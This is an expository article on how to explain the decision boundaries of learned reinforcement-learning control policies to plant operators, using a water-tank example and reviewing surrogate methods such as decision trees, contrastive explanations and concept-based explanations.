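# Explaining the decision boundaries of learned control policies to operators

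## Learned control policies, decision boundaries and operators

A control policy is a rule that turns measurements of a system into an action. A household thermostat, for example, switches the heating on below 19 degrees. In a learned control policy, a computer program finds the rule instead of a person writing it. The program uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and usually stores the rule in a neural network as thousands of numerical weights. The policy's decision boundary is the set of conditions at which it switches from one action to another, like the thermostat's 19 degrees, but nobody can read these conditions off the network's weights.

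Operators have the most reason to know where the decision boundary lies. An operator is someone who has professional knowledge of the controlled system and either supervises the policy or acts on its advice. Shift workers at a waterworks, air traffic controllers and intensive-care doctors can all be operators, and most people in such jobs have no training in machine learning.

### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

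*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard definitions, which describe a loop. At each step, the policy receives a state, the set of measurements available at that moment, and returns an action. The system then moves to a new state, and the training program receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. Developers decide how the reward is calculated. For a water tank, they might set a small penalty for every hour a pump runs and a large one whenever the level drops too low. They don't specify when the pump should start, so the policy has to learn this in training.

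Training aims at the largest total of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. Many methods therefore estimate a Q-value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a): the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. One widely used method, Q-learning, corrects these estimates after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

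Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is −1, the best Q-value in the next state is 14 and γ is 0.9. The new target is −1 + 0.9 × 14 = 11.6. If α is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 10.16. After many such corrections, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the Q-values, and the method is called deep reinforcement learning.

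### The boundary between two actions

The decision boundary between actions a and b is the set of states at which Q(s, a) = Q(s, b) and no other action scores higher. The second condition matters when there are three or more actions. If a and b tie at 5 while c scores 8, the policy takes c on both sides of the tie, so the tie is not a decision boundary.

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) describes a decision boundary as the edge shared by two regions of states, with a different action being best in each region. With one measurement, as in the thermostat, the edge is a point. With two it is a curve, and with three or more it is a surface, which is difficult to draw.

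An invented example with two measurements shows the parts. A tank has a level of h metres and a low limit of 1 m, and its level is falling at d metres an hour. The policy can start a second pump or leave it off. Suppose that training has produced Q-values whose difference is

D = Q(on) − Q(off) = 2d − h + 1

The policy starts the pump when D is positive, so the boundary is the line h = 1 + 2d. When the level h is 3 m and the rate of fall d is 0.8 m an hour, D = 1.6 − 3 + 1 = −0.4 and the pump stays off. At that rate of fall, the pump starts as the level drops below 2.6 m. A faster fall raises the switching level, which is 3 m at a fall of 1 m an hour.

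The equation of the line can also be written as (h − 1)/d = 2, which means that the tank will reach its low limit in two hours at the present rate. A waterworks operator would recognise the boundary D = 0 if it were stated as "The second pump starts when the tank is less than two hours from the low limit." Real policies can seldom be translated so neatly, but the example shows that one boundary can have several correct descriptions, some much more useful to an operator than others.

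Only the sign of D decides the action, so adding 50 to both Q-values, or doubling them, does not move the boundary. Pokou (2026) makes this point in general form in *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes* and concludes that a boundary can be much simpler than the Q-values behind it. In the paper's stock-ordering and queue-admission problems, each with two measurements, the best possible policy consisted of a few connected regions with fairly simple edges. These were small textbook problems with exactly computed solutions, though, so the result is only weak evidence about large networks. When three standard reinforcement learning methods learned the queue problems, their policies differed from the exact solution in 12 to 13 per cent of states, so an operator who correctly works out where a good controller ought to switch may still be wrong about the controller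 in the plant.

The size of D is also informative. Pokou proves that, with two actions, the loss from one wrong choice equals the gap between the two Q-values, so errors close to the boundary cause little loss. The proof applies to exact Q-values, but a trained policy has only estimates. The loss also counts only what the reward measures, which may leave out something the operator cares about, such as wear on the pump.

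Some policies assign each action a probability instead of a Q-value. For these, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) places the boundary where two actions are equally likely. Using probabilities in place of Q-values is reasonable as long as actions with similar probabilities are of similar quality. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) interprets probabilities this way and treats near-equal values as showing no clear preference. Under this interpretation, the boundary is the middle of a band in which either action would do.

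Formulas like the tank's do exist for policies that came out of training. CartPole is a standard test problem in which a simulated cart must move left or right to keep a pole upright, and its state has four measurements. *ReShap* (2026) reprints boundaries that an earlier method, SILVER, produced for two CartPole policies with different training methods. They come from a surrogate, a simpler model that developers fit to imitate the policy so that people can read it. The first is

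0.5 × cart position + 0.687 × cart speed + 1.09 × pole angle + pole's turning speed + 0.018 = 0

In the second policy, the weight on cart position is 0.193 and the weight on the pole's turning speed is unchanged. Both policies perform the same task, but one gives the cart's position more than twice as much influence as the other does.

### Policies that set a continuous quantity

Many controllers set a continuous quantity, such as a valve opening, a dose or a force. The action then differs slightly between almost any two neighbouring states. Operators can still recognise when the action crosses a threshold such as zero, when it reaches the most the equipment can deliver (saturation), and when the policy changes from one way of responding to another (a change of regime).

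Suppose the tank's second pump had a variable speed, and the policy set it at 50 × (2d − h + 1) per cent, limited to between 0 and 100. With the level falling at 1.5 m an hour (d = 1.5), the pump would start at h = 4 m and reach full speed at h = 2 m. An explanation should include both levels. An operator would want to know beforehand that the policy can't make the pump run any faster below 2 m.

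*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) describes a surrogate of a trained policy for a small car in a valley. The car must first back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. The surrogate has three regions, each with its own linear rule, and a threshold at a position of about −0.828, where the force changes from negative to positive.

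Saturation is common. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) trained controllers on simulated tasks such as walking and balancing. They found that controllers able to choose any force often used only the two extremes, which engineers call bang-bang control. When the researchers allowed only the extremes, performance on most tasks was almost as good. A theoretical reason is that, when large actions carry no penalty, the best action in many problems jumps from one extreme to the other as a certain quantity changes sign, as the tank's pump does with D. Penalizing large actions weakens the effect. In a cart-and-pole task with such a penalty, the controller used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to hold it there. So a controller designed to produce continuous actions may have an ordinary two-action boundary in practice, and developers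 should check for one before trying anything more elaborate.

Changes of regime are harder to define. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks made of ReLU units, a common component whose output is zero for any negative input. Such a network divides the possible states into regions and applies a linear control law in each. The researchers compare this with gain scheduling, in which engineers deliberately use different controller settings for different operating conditions. The comparison helps a control engineer only up to a point, because the number of regions grows with the number of units, and at most edges only the slope of the response changes, which no operator would notice. Someone has to merge the regions into a few regimes worth naming, and their number is partly a matter of choice. On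 another small task, *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization* reports nine regions with one minimum spacing and three with a wider one.

### Competence limits

A competence limit is the edge of the conditions in which developers trained or tested the policy well enough for anyone to rely on it. It is easy to confuse with a decision boundary because both are lines in the same space of measurements.

Suppose the tank's level never fell faster than 1.5 m an hour in training, and then a main bursts and the level falls at 3 m an hour from 5 m. The formula gives D = 6 − 5 + 1 = 2, which is far from the boundary and strongly favours starting the pump. Starting it may well be right, but nothing in the training supports that choice. At a level of 2.6 m and a fall of 0.8 m an hour, D is zero, even though these conditions are well within those seen in training. The size of the gap between Q-values therefore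 doesn't show whether the policy is competent in a given situation.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes a user's view of a system's reliability as a function that marks each input true if the user trusts the system to get it right, and false otherwise. An operator needs to know the decision boundary as well as something like this function, because the function does not show where, among the inputs marked true, the policy changes its action.

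### Who knows what

Studies of explanation often sort people into experts and novices. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that a single scale hides what people know, and they separate knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the domain. For control policies, knowledge of the particular system is also useful. Domain knowledge includes how tanks drain and what the low limit protects, and machine learning knowledge includes what a Q-value is. Someone could know all of this and still not know that this policy starts the second pump when the tank is two hours from its low limit, because another policy for the same tank might wait until one hour.

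An experiment in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) shows the value of this last kind of knowledge in an extreme case. Participants commanded units in a combat game with the help of AI systems in which the researchers had planted faults. One system failed whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Neither tactical skill nor technical training would lead anyone to guess that. Participants who understood the faults made better choices about when to switch the AI on, and they could also lure enemies out of that quarter and keep using the AI. A game with planted faults is very different from a control room, but learned policies can have oddities that are just as hard to guess.

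Developers are usually machine-learning specialists, trained to build or inspect learned models. They know the reward and the training conditions but may know little about how the plant behaves in difficult conditions. Operators know the plant but may know little about the reward or the training conditions. Their knowledge of the particular learned system starts near zero and grows with every shift, though they learn little about how it behaves in rare conditions. Lay participants, who are the subjects of many experiments, have neither domain nor machine-learning training. They learn the rules of a game from a short introduction and learn about the policy from whatever explanation the researchers provide.

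Results from lay participants may not carry over to operators, because a lay participant has no prior opinion about when the pump should start. An operator has one, perhaps from twenty years of starting it by hand, and the explanation has to correct or confirm it. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man who has lung disease and lives beside a waste incinerator. An explanation of his disease has to tell the listener either where he lives or what the particles do to lungs, whichever the listener doesn't already know. An explanation for an operator also has to supply what the operator doesn't know, which is seldom how pumps work. An explanation in terms of Q-values may tell the operator nothing.

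### What an operator does with the boundary

The first use of a decision boundary is to anticipate what the policy will do. With the tank at 3 m and falling at 0.8 m an hour, an operator who knows the boundary can expect the second pump to start in half an hour. Otherwise, the start is unexpected, and the operator has to work out whether it is normal or a fault.

An operator who can anticipate what the policy will do can intervene in time. If a fitter plans to isolate the second pump in twenty minutes for an hour's work, the operator can foresee the conflict and either postpone the job or slow the fall by other means so that the tank stays on the "off" side of the boundary.

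When the policy only advises, the boundary helps the operator decide whether to accept the advice. Suppose the policy recommends the second pump at 2.4 m and a fall of 0.8 m an hour, but the operator knows that a hydrant test is causing the fall and will end in ten minutes. The boundary depends only on h and d, so the recommendation cannot account for the test, and the operator can reasonably reject it. If ordinary demand were causing the fall, the operator would have little reason to object. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, likewise expect a good explanation to teach people when to trust a system and when to contest its decisions.

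People have much more time to study an explanation when testing a policy than when it is running. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) want people with domain knowledge to help test a policy's limits and decide whether it is ready for service. Once the policy is running, they ask for explanations that are quick, concise and unobtrusive. A chart of the whole boundary is suitable for testing, but a short message such as "second pump in about 30 minutes" is more suitable during operation.

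### How researchers measure success

In a prediction task, people say what the policy will do in new states, and their score is the share they get right. Fidelity is the share of states in which a surrogate or explanation gives the same action as the policy, and researchers can compute it without participants. Self-rated understanding is how well a person thinks they understand the policy, usually reported on a questionnaire scale. Acceptance is how readily a person approves the system's proposals. Reliance is how far a person lets the system's output determine what they do, and it is appropriate only if it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability.

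Researchers disagree about which of these measures to trust. Gyevnar and Towers argue that self-ratings measure opinions and are weak evidence of whether an explanation works, so they want tests of behaviour, such as prediction. *XRL-Bench* (2024) relies mainly on measures that involve no people, such as fidelity, because human judges may favour an explanation for being persuasive. Both concerns are sound, but behavioural tests are better suited to operators, since an explanation can match the policy perfectly and still make no sense to the person reading it.

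Prediction and fidelity also share a weakness, because both scores can be high even if the boundary is ignored. If the tank's second pump is off in 95 per cent of recorded states, a participant who always answers "off" scores 95 per cent, and so does a surrogate that always outputs "off". Testing on states close to the boundary, on both sides, exposes the problem.

What a comprehension task measures also depends on what participants can see. In Qian and Zhao's task, participants saw states from a video game together with the surrogate and used the surrogate to work out the action. A high score shows that people can follow the surrogate. Whether they could also predict the policy's actions depends on the surrogate's fidelity.

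Acceptance needs the most careful interpretation, because an operator who approves every proposal has perfect acceptance, even if some of those proposals are unsuitable because the main has burst.

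## Theory: why explanations built for developers can fail operators

Many methods for explaining a policy began as tools for its developers. Researchers have given four reasons why such an explanation may be of little use to an operator. It may use words that the operator understands differently, answer a question the operator did not ask, or draw attention away from the plant. Its designers may also have judged it only by their own reactions. These arguments are theoretical, but experiments can test a prediction from each.

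### The policy's inputs and the operator's concepts

A policy receives the measurements its developers chose, in a form that made training easy. For a water tank, these might be the last six flow readings and the level as a number between 0 and 1. An operator thinks about the same tank in terms of hours of supply, the morning peak and the pump that has been noisy since Tuesday. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this difference a vocabulary mismatch.

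The mismatch is harder to notice when both groups use the same word. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey of studies with human participants, reports that a model's "confidence" is usually the probability it assigns to its own answer. An operator may take "95 per cent confidence" to mean that the system has been right 19 times out of 20, which the number doesn't guarantee. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) calls a sequence of chess moves optimal when the program under study rates it highest, but an operator would expect the optimal action to be the best one for the plant.

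| Word | Meaning for a machine-learning specialist | Likely meaning for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| State | The measurements the policy receives at one moment | The condition of the whole plant, including things no sensor measures |
| Policy | The rule that maps each state to an action | A written instruction from management |
| Reward | A number that scores each step in training | A benefit to somebody, such as a bonus |
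| Value | The total future reward to expect | A reading on an instrument, such as 2.6 m |
| Confidence | In Ma's survey, usually the probability a model gives to its own answer | Good grounds for relying on the advice |
| Optimal | In the chess study by Schut and colleagues, best by the program's own rating | Best for the plant, with pump wear and staffing included |
| Stable | Of training: results no longer swing widely between updates | Of a tank or patient: not getting worse |

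The technical meanings of state, policy, reward and value are the standard ones in Saulières's survey. The ordinary working senses in the right-hand column are illustrations, not survey findings. The words in the table are riskier than an unfamiliar term like "Q-value", because an operator will ask what "Q-value" means but can read that "training is stable and the action is optimal" without suspecting a misunderstanding.

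If vocabulary is an obstacle, operators should predict the tank policy's actions better from "less than two hours from the low limit" than from h < 1 + 2d, although both describe the same boundary. Equal scores would suggest that the difficulty has another cause.

### Why, why not, when and what if

Developers usually want to know whether a model works correctly. One common tool is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a decision. If the day of the week dominated the tank policy's decisions, a developer would suspect a flaw in training. The same scores wouldn't tell an operator why the pump is still off at 2.8 m. Ehsan and Riedl point out in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) that the engineer of a self-driving car and its passenger may need different explanations.

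Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied the questions people ask about context-aware applications, programs that respond to sensor readings such as a person's location. Their question types include what, why, why not, what if and how to. The table applies several of these, along with "when", to the tank policy with the level at 2.8 m and falling at 0.8 m an hour.

| Type | Operator's question | Answer from the decision boundary |
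|---|---|---|
| Why not | Why hasn't the second pump started? | The tank is two and a quarter hours from the low limit, and the policy waits until two |
| When | When will it start? | In 15 minutes, if the fall stays the same |
| What if | What if the fall speeds up to 1 m an hour? | The pump starts at once |
| How to | How can I delay the start? | Slow the fall; at 0.6 m an hour, the pump starts in an hour |
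| Why | (15 minutes later) Why did it start? | The tank came within two hours of the low limit |

The answers all come from one boundary, so an operator who has learned it can work them out without asking. But they may not be equally useful. An experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami suggested that answers to "why" and "why not" questions improved understanding and trust, while answers to "what if" and "how to" did little. The participants weren't supervising a plant, though, and an operator scheduling a repair has an obvious use for "what if".

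"Why not" questions have a large literature. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that people want contrastive explanations. Someone who asks why P happened usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what they expected but often leave unsaid. In one of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either.

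Suppose the tank policy had a third option, opening a link to a neighbouring tank. The policy starts the second pump, and an operator who expected it to open the link asks why. "Because the level is falling fast" is true, but it would be an equally good reason to open the link. The operator needs to know why the policy chose the pump over the link, perhaps because the neighbouring tank was low. Such an answer can also be shorter than a full account, because it can leave out causes the two actions share.

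Computer-generated explanations often use a different foil. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), existing methods commonly use the closest alternative outcome that would change the model's decision, but the foil should reflect what the person was thinking. For the tank, the closest alternative might be waiting, and the explanation would be that the policy would have waited if the level had been 10 cm higher. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to differ for the policy to choose another action. It is correct but leaves out the link. With only two actions the problem mostly disappears, because the operator can only have expected the other one. An experiment would therefore need at least three actions to show whether using the operator's own foil helps.

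The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, dispute that every such question has a foil. They think people often ask plain questions out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes. A trainee operator might ask about the tank policy for this reason. Van Bouwel and Weber also describe contrasts over time, where someone asks why a thing has one property now and had another earlier. For example, an operator might ask, "Why did the pump start now and not an hour ago?" Answering this means saying when the tank crossed the decision boundary.

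Miller also concludes that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. This is a reason not to explain the pump's start by displaying scores of 8.2 for "on" and 7.9 for "off". An operator can see from these scores that "on" scored higher, but not why.

### Attention, mental models and trust

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. At the waterworks, an operator perceives the tank's level and how fast it is falling, understands how soon it will reach its low limit, and uses the decision boundary to project when the second pump will start. An explanation of why the pump started this morning helps with understanding but may add little to projection, and the operator could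 miss a change in the level while reading it.

Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) raise a similar worry in *Sensible AI*, drawing on the organisational theorist Karl Weick's account of sensemaking, or how people make sense of surprising events. In this account, people divide their attention between understanding an event and doing their other work, and they stop looking for an explanation once they have one plausible enough to carry on with. If so, a busy operator would tend to accept the first plausible explanation, whether or not it is accurate. Kaur and colleagues argue from theory and illustrative cases, not from an experiment with operators.

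In one of their cases, a doctor uses diagnostic software that can show which symptoms mattered most without warning that the patient belongs to a group with little training data. They conclude that better explanations will never be enough to make such systems reliable to use. That seems too strong, since an interface could show a warning about thin training data. Their more modest point, that an accurate explanation of a decision can omit what the user most needs to know, applies equally to control policies.

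A mental model is a person's idea of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue that operators of power grids, railways and air traffic need mental models of the controlled system, of the AI's capabilities and limits, of their own strengths and weaknesses, and of how their colleagues' decisions interact. Explaining a decision boundary improves only the model of the AI, so an operator who understands the boundary perfectly could still be surprised by what a colleague does.

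Trust calibration means matching trust to how reliable the system is in the present conditions. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong. For example, if the tank's level sensor sticks at 4 m while the tank drains, the policy leaves the second pump off, and an operator who trusts it does nothing. Under-reliance is rejecting the system when it is right. If the policy can safely wait until 2.6 m to start the pump, an operator who takes over at 3 m out of habit is under-relying on it.

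Explaining the boundary might persuade the second operator to let the policy wait. It wouldn't reveal the stuck sensor to the first operator, and it could make matters worse by leading that operator to expect the pump to be off at a displayed level of 4 m. Kaur and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept a system's output whether or not it was correct. Miller notes that an explainer who wants to win trust might do better with a convincing explanation than with the most likely one. An explanation chosen that way would poorly serve an operator who has to catch the policy's mistakes.

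One response is to show operators several options, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single answer. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool that does this in a power-grid control room. It leaves the choice to the operator's judgement and aims to reduce both errors. The options come from an optimisation program, not a learned policy, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues report no measurements of whether the errors became rarer.

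If the argument about attention is right, a fuller explanation could raise operators' scores on an untimed prediction task and still worsen their performance during a busy shift. If the argument about trust is right, some explanations will lead operators to accept more bad proposals as well as more good ones, which only experiments that include bad proposals can detect.

### Designers who test explanations on themselves

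Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argue that most AI researchers build explanations for themselves. They borrow a phrase from the software designer Alan Cooper, who wrote that when programmers control a product's design, "the inmates are running the asylum". A chart of Q-values may seem clear to a developer only because the developer already knows what the policy does and what the numbers mean.

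To see how common the problem was, Miller and colleagues examined a reading list that the explainable-AI community had compiled for a 2017 workshop. Of the 17 papers they judged to be on topic, 11 cited no relevant research on how people explain things to each other, and only one based its method on such research. Four of the 14 papers with something to evaluate used data from studies of human behaviour. The researchers call the survey illustrative, and it is too small and too old to describe the field today. It also shows only that few researchers had checked whether explanations designed by intuition work, not that such explanations fail.

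Researchers had tested explanations of learned policies less than explanations of simpler models. In a survey dating from May 2022 but published later, Ma found a lack of studies in which non-specialists used explanations of complex models, including those trained by reinforcement learning. Recruiting lay participants only partly solves the problem, because they differ from operators too. If the argument is right, developers' ratings will be a poor guide to how well operators can use an explanation. Researchers can test this by giving both groups the same prediction task.

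### Explanations in a vocabulary the user supplies

Plain language alone does not solve the vocabulary problem. Ehsan and Riedl asked people to play *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog must cross a road and a river, and to explain each move aloud. They trained a network on these explanations to produce similar ones for a reinforcement learning policy that played the game. The policy received only a small area around the frog. One version of the network used the same area. Another used the whole screen, so it could mention things that had played no part in the policy's decision. Participants without technical knowledge of the system generally preferred the more detailed explanations, the kind the whole-screen version was meant to produce.

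At a waterworks, the equivalent would be a message that the pump started because of a hydrant test, when the policy receives only the water level and how fast it is falling. Ehsan and Riedl accept that their method gives up accuracy about the policy's reasoning in return for speed.

Sreedharan and colleagues also use the user's words, but they test each word against the system's behaviour before using it in an explanation. Their method has five steps:

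1. People who know the task list the concepts they think matter, such as "next to the skull" in a video game. Each concept must be either true or false in any given state.
2. Developers train a classifier for each concept, a small model that learns from examples whether the concept is true in a state.
3. The user proposes an alternative plan. The program simulates it and finds either that one of its actions fails or that the plan costs more than the original.
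4. If an action fails, the program lists every concept that is false at that moment. It then samples similar states in which the action succeeds, and deletes any concept that is false in one of them. It reports a concept that survives as the missing condition.
5. If the alternative only costs more, the program looks for a small set of concepts that accounts for the extra cost, such as "attacking costs at least 500 when the skull is on the left".

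Suppose the tank operator asks why the policy didn't open the link to the neighbouring tank, and a simulation shows that the link would have delivered no water. Two of the operators' concepts were false then, "neighbour more than half full" and "night tariff". The program finds a state in which the link worked during the day, so it removes "night tariff" from the possible reasons. In every sampled state where the link worked, the neighbour was more than half full, so the explanation is that the link can't help because the neighbouring tank is too low.

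Classifiers make mistakes, so the full method keeps a probability for each concept and deletes a concept only when its probability becomes very low. If no concepts remain, the program reports that the list is incomplete. This safeguard is valuable because an explanation built from people's own concepts could easily confirm what they already believe.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and on versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. For two versions of the puzzle, 13 graduate students supplied 63 concepts, and the researchers used 50 of them. The program found the correct reason in every test. Other students then played a Sokoban game in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. Those who received concept explanations after a mistake finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who received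 saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a decision.

The comparison favours concepts, but a message that the switch must be on almost reveals the solution. Finishing a puzzle is also different from predicting a policy. None of the participants was an operator, and the researchers produced the plans by playing the games, so no learned policy was involved.

The method can also justify a policy's decision without explaining it. Miller distinguishes an explanation of how a system reached a decision from a justification, which shows only that the decision was good. Finding that the link would have failed justifies starting the pump, but the policy may have started it for another reason, perhaps because training included few cases with the link open. To describe the decision boundary, developers could adapt the search to sample states in which the policy chooses the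 link instead of states in which the link works.

### Distinctions for which operators have no word

A more basic objection is that a policy may rely on a distinction that no operator has named. Even if developers collect the operators' concepts carefully, their list will then be incomplete. Schut and colleagues describe this problem with two overlapping sets, human knowledge (H) and machine knowledge (M). In their view, most research on explanation deals only with the overlap. They looked for concepts in the rest of M and tried to teach them to people.

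Their machine was AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which they represent by a vector v. For a given position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences that it rated lower, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied

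v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred sequence and z⁻ is its activity along a lower-rated one. The condition means that the concept is at least as strongly present throughout the preferred sequence as in the lower-rated one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Most of the vectors were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. A second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, because network activity from human games could represent them as well as activity from AlphaZero's games. A concept that passes this filter is probably unusual in human play, though someone may still have thought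 of it.

Four chess grandmasters then took part in an experiment in which they solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and solved new ones. Nobody gave them a name or definition for any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
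| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, which suggests that people can learn a machine's distinctions from examples without having a word for them. But the evidence is thin. Each player solved only 12 to 16 puzzles at a time, so the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. There was no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The teaching also failed to convey one concept, giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching but missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that players give more weight to familiar principles, such as keeping the king safe. Operators with long-standing habits might have the same difficulty.

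Developers could try a similar approach with operators by showing them groups of states on either side of a decision boundary and asking them to predict the action in new states. Being able to predict the policy doesn't necessarily mean operators should adopt its distinctions in their own decisions. AlphaZero plays better than any human, so its distinctions are probably worth copying. A distinction in a tank policy might be an accident of training, similar to the fault planted in the combat game, which depended on the number of marines being odd. Operators would still need to learn the distinction to predict the policy, but developers should first find out whether it improves control or needs fixing.

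## Tests without people: stating a whole policy as rules or regions

Developers can also try to write down a policy's boundaries so that operators don't have to infer them from examples. They usually fit a surrogate to the policy's recorded decisions and compute how closely the two agree. All the controllers in the work described here were learned and ran in simulators, and most played games.

### The tank policy as a decision tree

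A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each comparing one measurement with a threshold. Every branch ends in a leaf, which gives an action. The tank policy starts the second pump when the level h is below 1 + 2d, where d is the rate of fall. Suppose developers fit trees to this policy using states spread evenly over levels from 1 to 5 m and rates of fall from 0 to 2 m an hour.

The simplest tree has one test and starts the pump if the level is below 3 m. It matches the policy's action in 75 per cent of states, but its mistakes can be large. When the level is falling at 0.2 m an hour, the tree starts the pump at 3 m, while the policy starts it eight hours later, at 1.4 m.

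A tree with four leaves first tests whether the rate of fall is below 1 m an hour. If it is, the pump starts below 2 m, and otherwise it starts below 4 m. This tree matches the policy in 87.5 per cent of states. Adding leaves improves the match slowly, because the boundary slopes and each test can only split the states parallel to one of the axes, so the tree approximates the slope with a staircase. A tree with k steps has 2k leaves and is wrong in 1/(4k) of states, so it needs 10 leaves to be right in 95 per cent of states and 50 for 99 per cent.

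A better variable removes the staircase. If developers give the tree the time left before the tank reaches its low limit as an input, it needs only one test: "Start if the level would reach the low limit within two hours." This test has the same boundary as the policy, so the two agree in every state in the range. Changing the variable improved both accuracy and readability, whereas adding leaves made the tree more accurate but harder to read.

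The rule still fails below 1 m. With the level at 0.9 m and rising by 0.1 m an hour (d = −0.1), D = −0.2 − 0.9 + 1 = −0.1, so the pump stays off. An operator who had learned the rule would expect the pump to be running, since the tank is already past its limit. The test covered only levels from 1 to 5 m, so its fidelity of 100 per cent does not reflect this failure.

### Extracting a tree from a network

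For a real network, nobody knows the boundary in advance. VIPER, which Solar Lezama, Pu and Bastani introduced in *Verifiable reinforcement learning via policy extraction* (2018), is a widely used way to extract a tree from one. It has five steps:

1. Run a controller in the simulator and record the states it reaches. In the first round this is the original policy, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
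2. Find out which action the original policy would take in each of these states, and add the results to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the recorded states, choosing a state more often if a wrong action there would cost more.
4. Fit a decision tree to the training set with a standard algorithm.
5. Repeat, and keep the best tree from all the rounds.

Running the tree in step 1 matters because its mistakes can lead to states the original policy would never have reached, and the tree has to learn what to do there too.

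*MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several controllers acting together, gives the weight in step 3 as

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the state under the original policy. If the policy always takes the best action, the weight is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. For the tank, this gap is the absolute value of D. D is 2.5 when the level is 1.5 m and falling at 1.5 m an hour, and 0.2 when the level is 2.4 m and falling at 0.8 m an hour, so the first state gets more than twelve times the weight of the second. For policies that produce action probabilities instead of Q-values, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* uses the logarithm of the probability.

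The weighting protects the reward. In the tank example, the one-test tree is wrong in 25 per cent of states, but those states carry only 12.5 per cent of the total weight. The states in which the ten-leaf tree is wrong carry 0.5 per cent. An operator who wants to know when the pump will start, however, needs the tree to be right near the boundary, where the weights are low. When the level is falling at 0.39 m an hour, the policy starts the pump at 1.78 m, while the ten-leaf tree starts it at 1.4 m, almost an hour later.

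Solar Lezama and colleagues tested VIPER on CartPole, on a version of the video game *Pong* that uses a symbolic state instead of the screen image, and on a toy game based on *Pong*. Each tree performed as well as the original network. Trees are also simple enough to allow mathematical proofs, and the researchers proved that the toy-game tree never loses and that the CartPole tree is stable. Such a proof would be useful at a plant if the tree replaced the network, but it would guarantee nothing about the network.

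The main complaint about VIPER is that its trees are too large. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), they are much smaller than those of an earlier method that ignored Q-values, but they don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also criticizes VIPER for growing trees with many nodes. People can't work through a deep tree by themselves, although a computer can always list the tests that led to an action.

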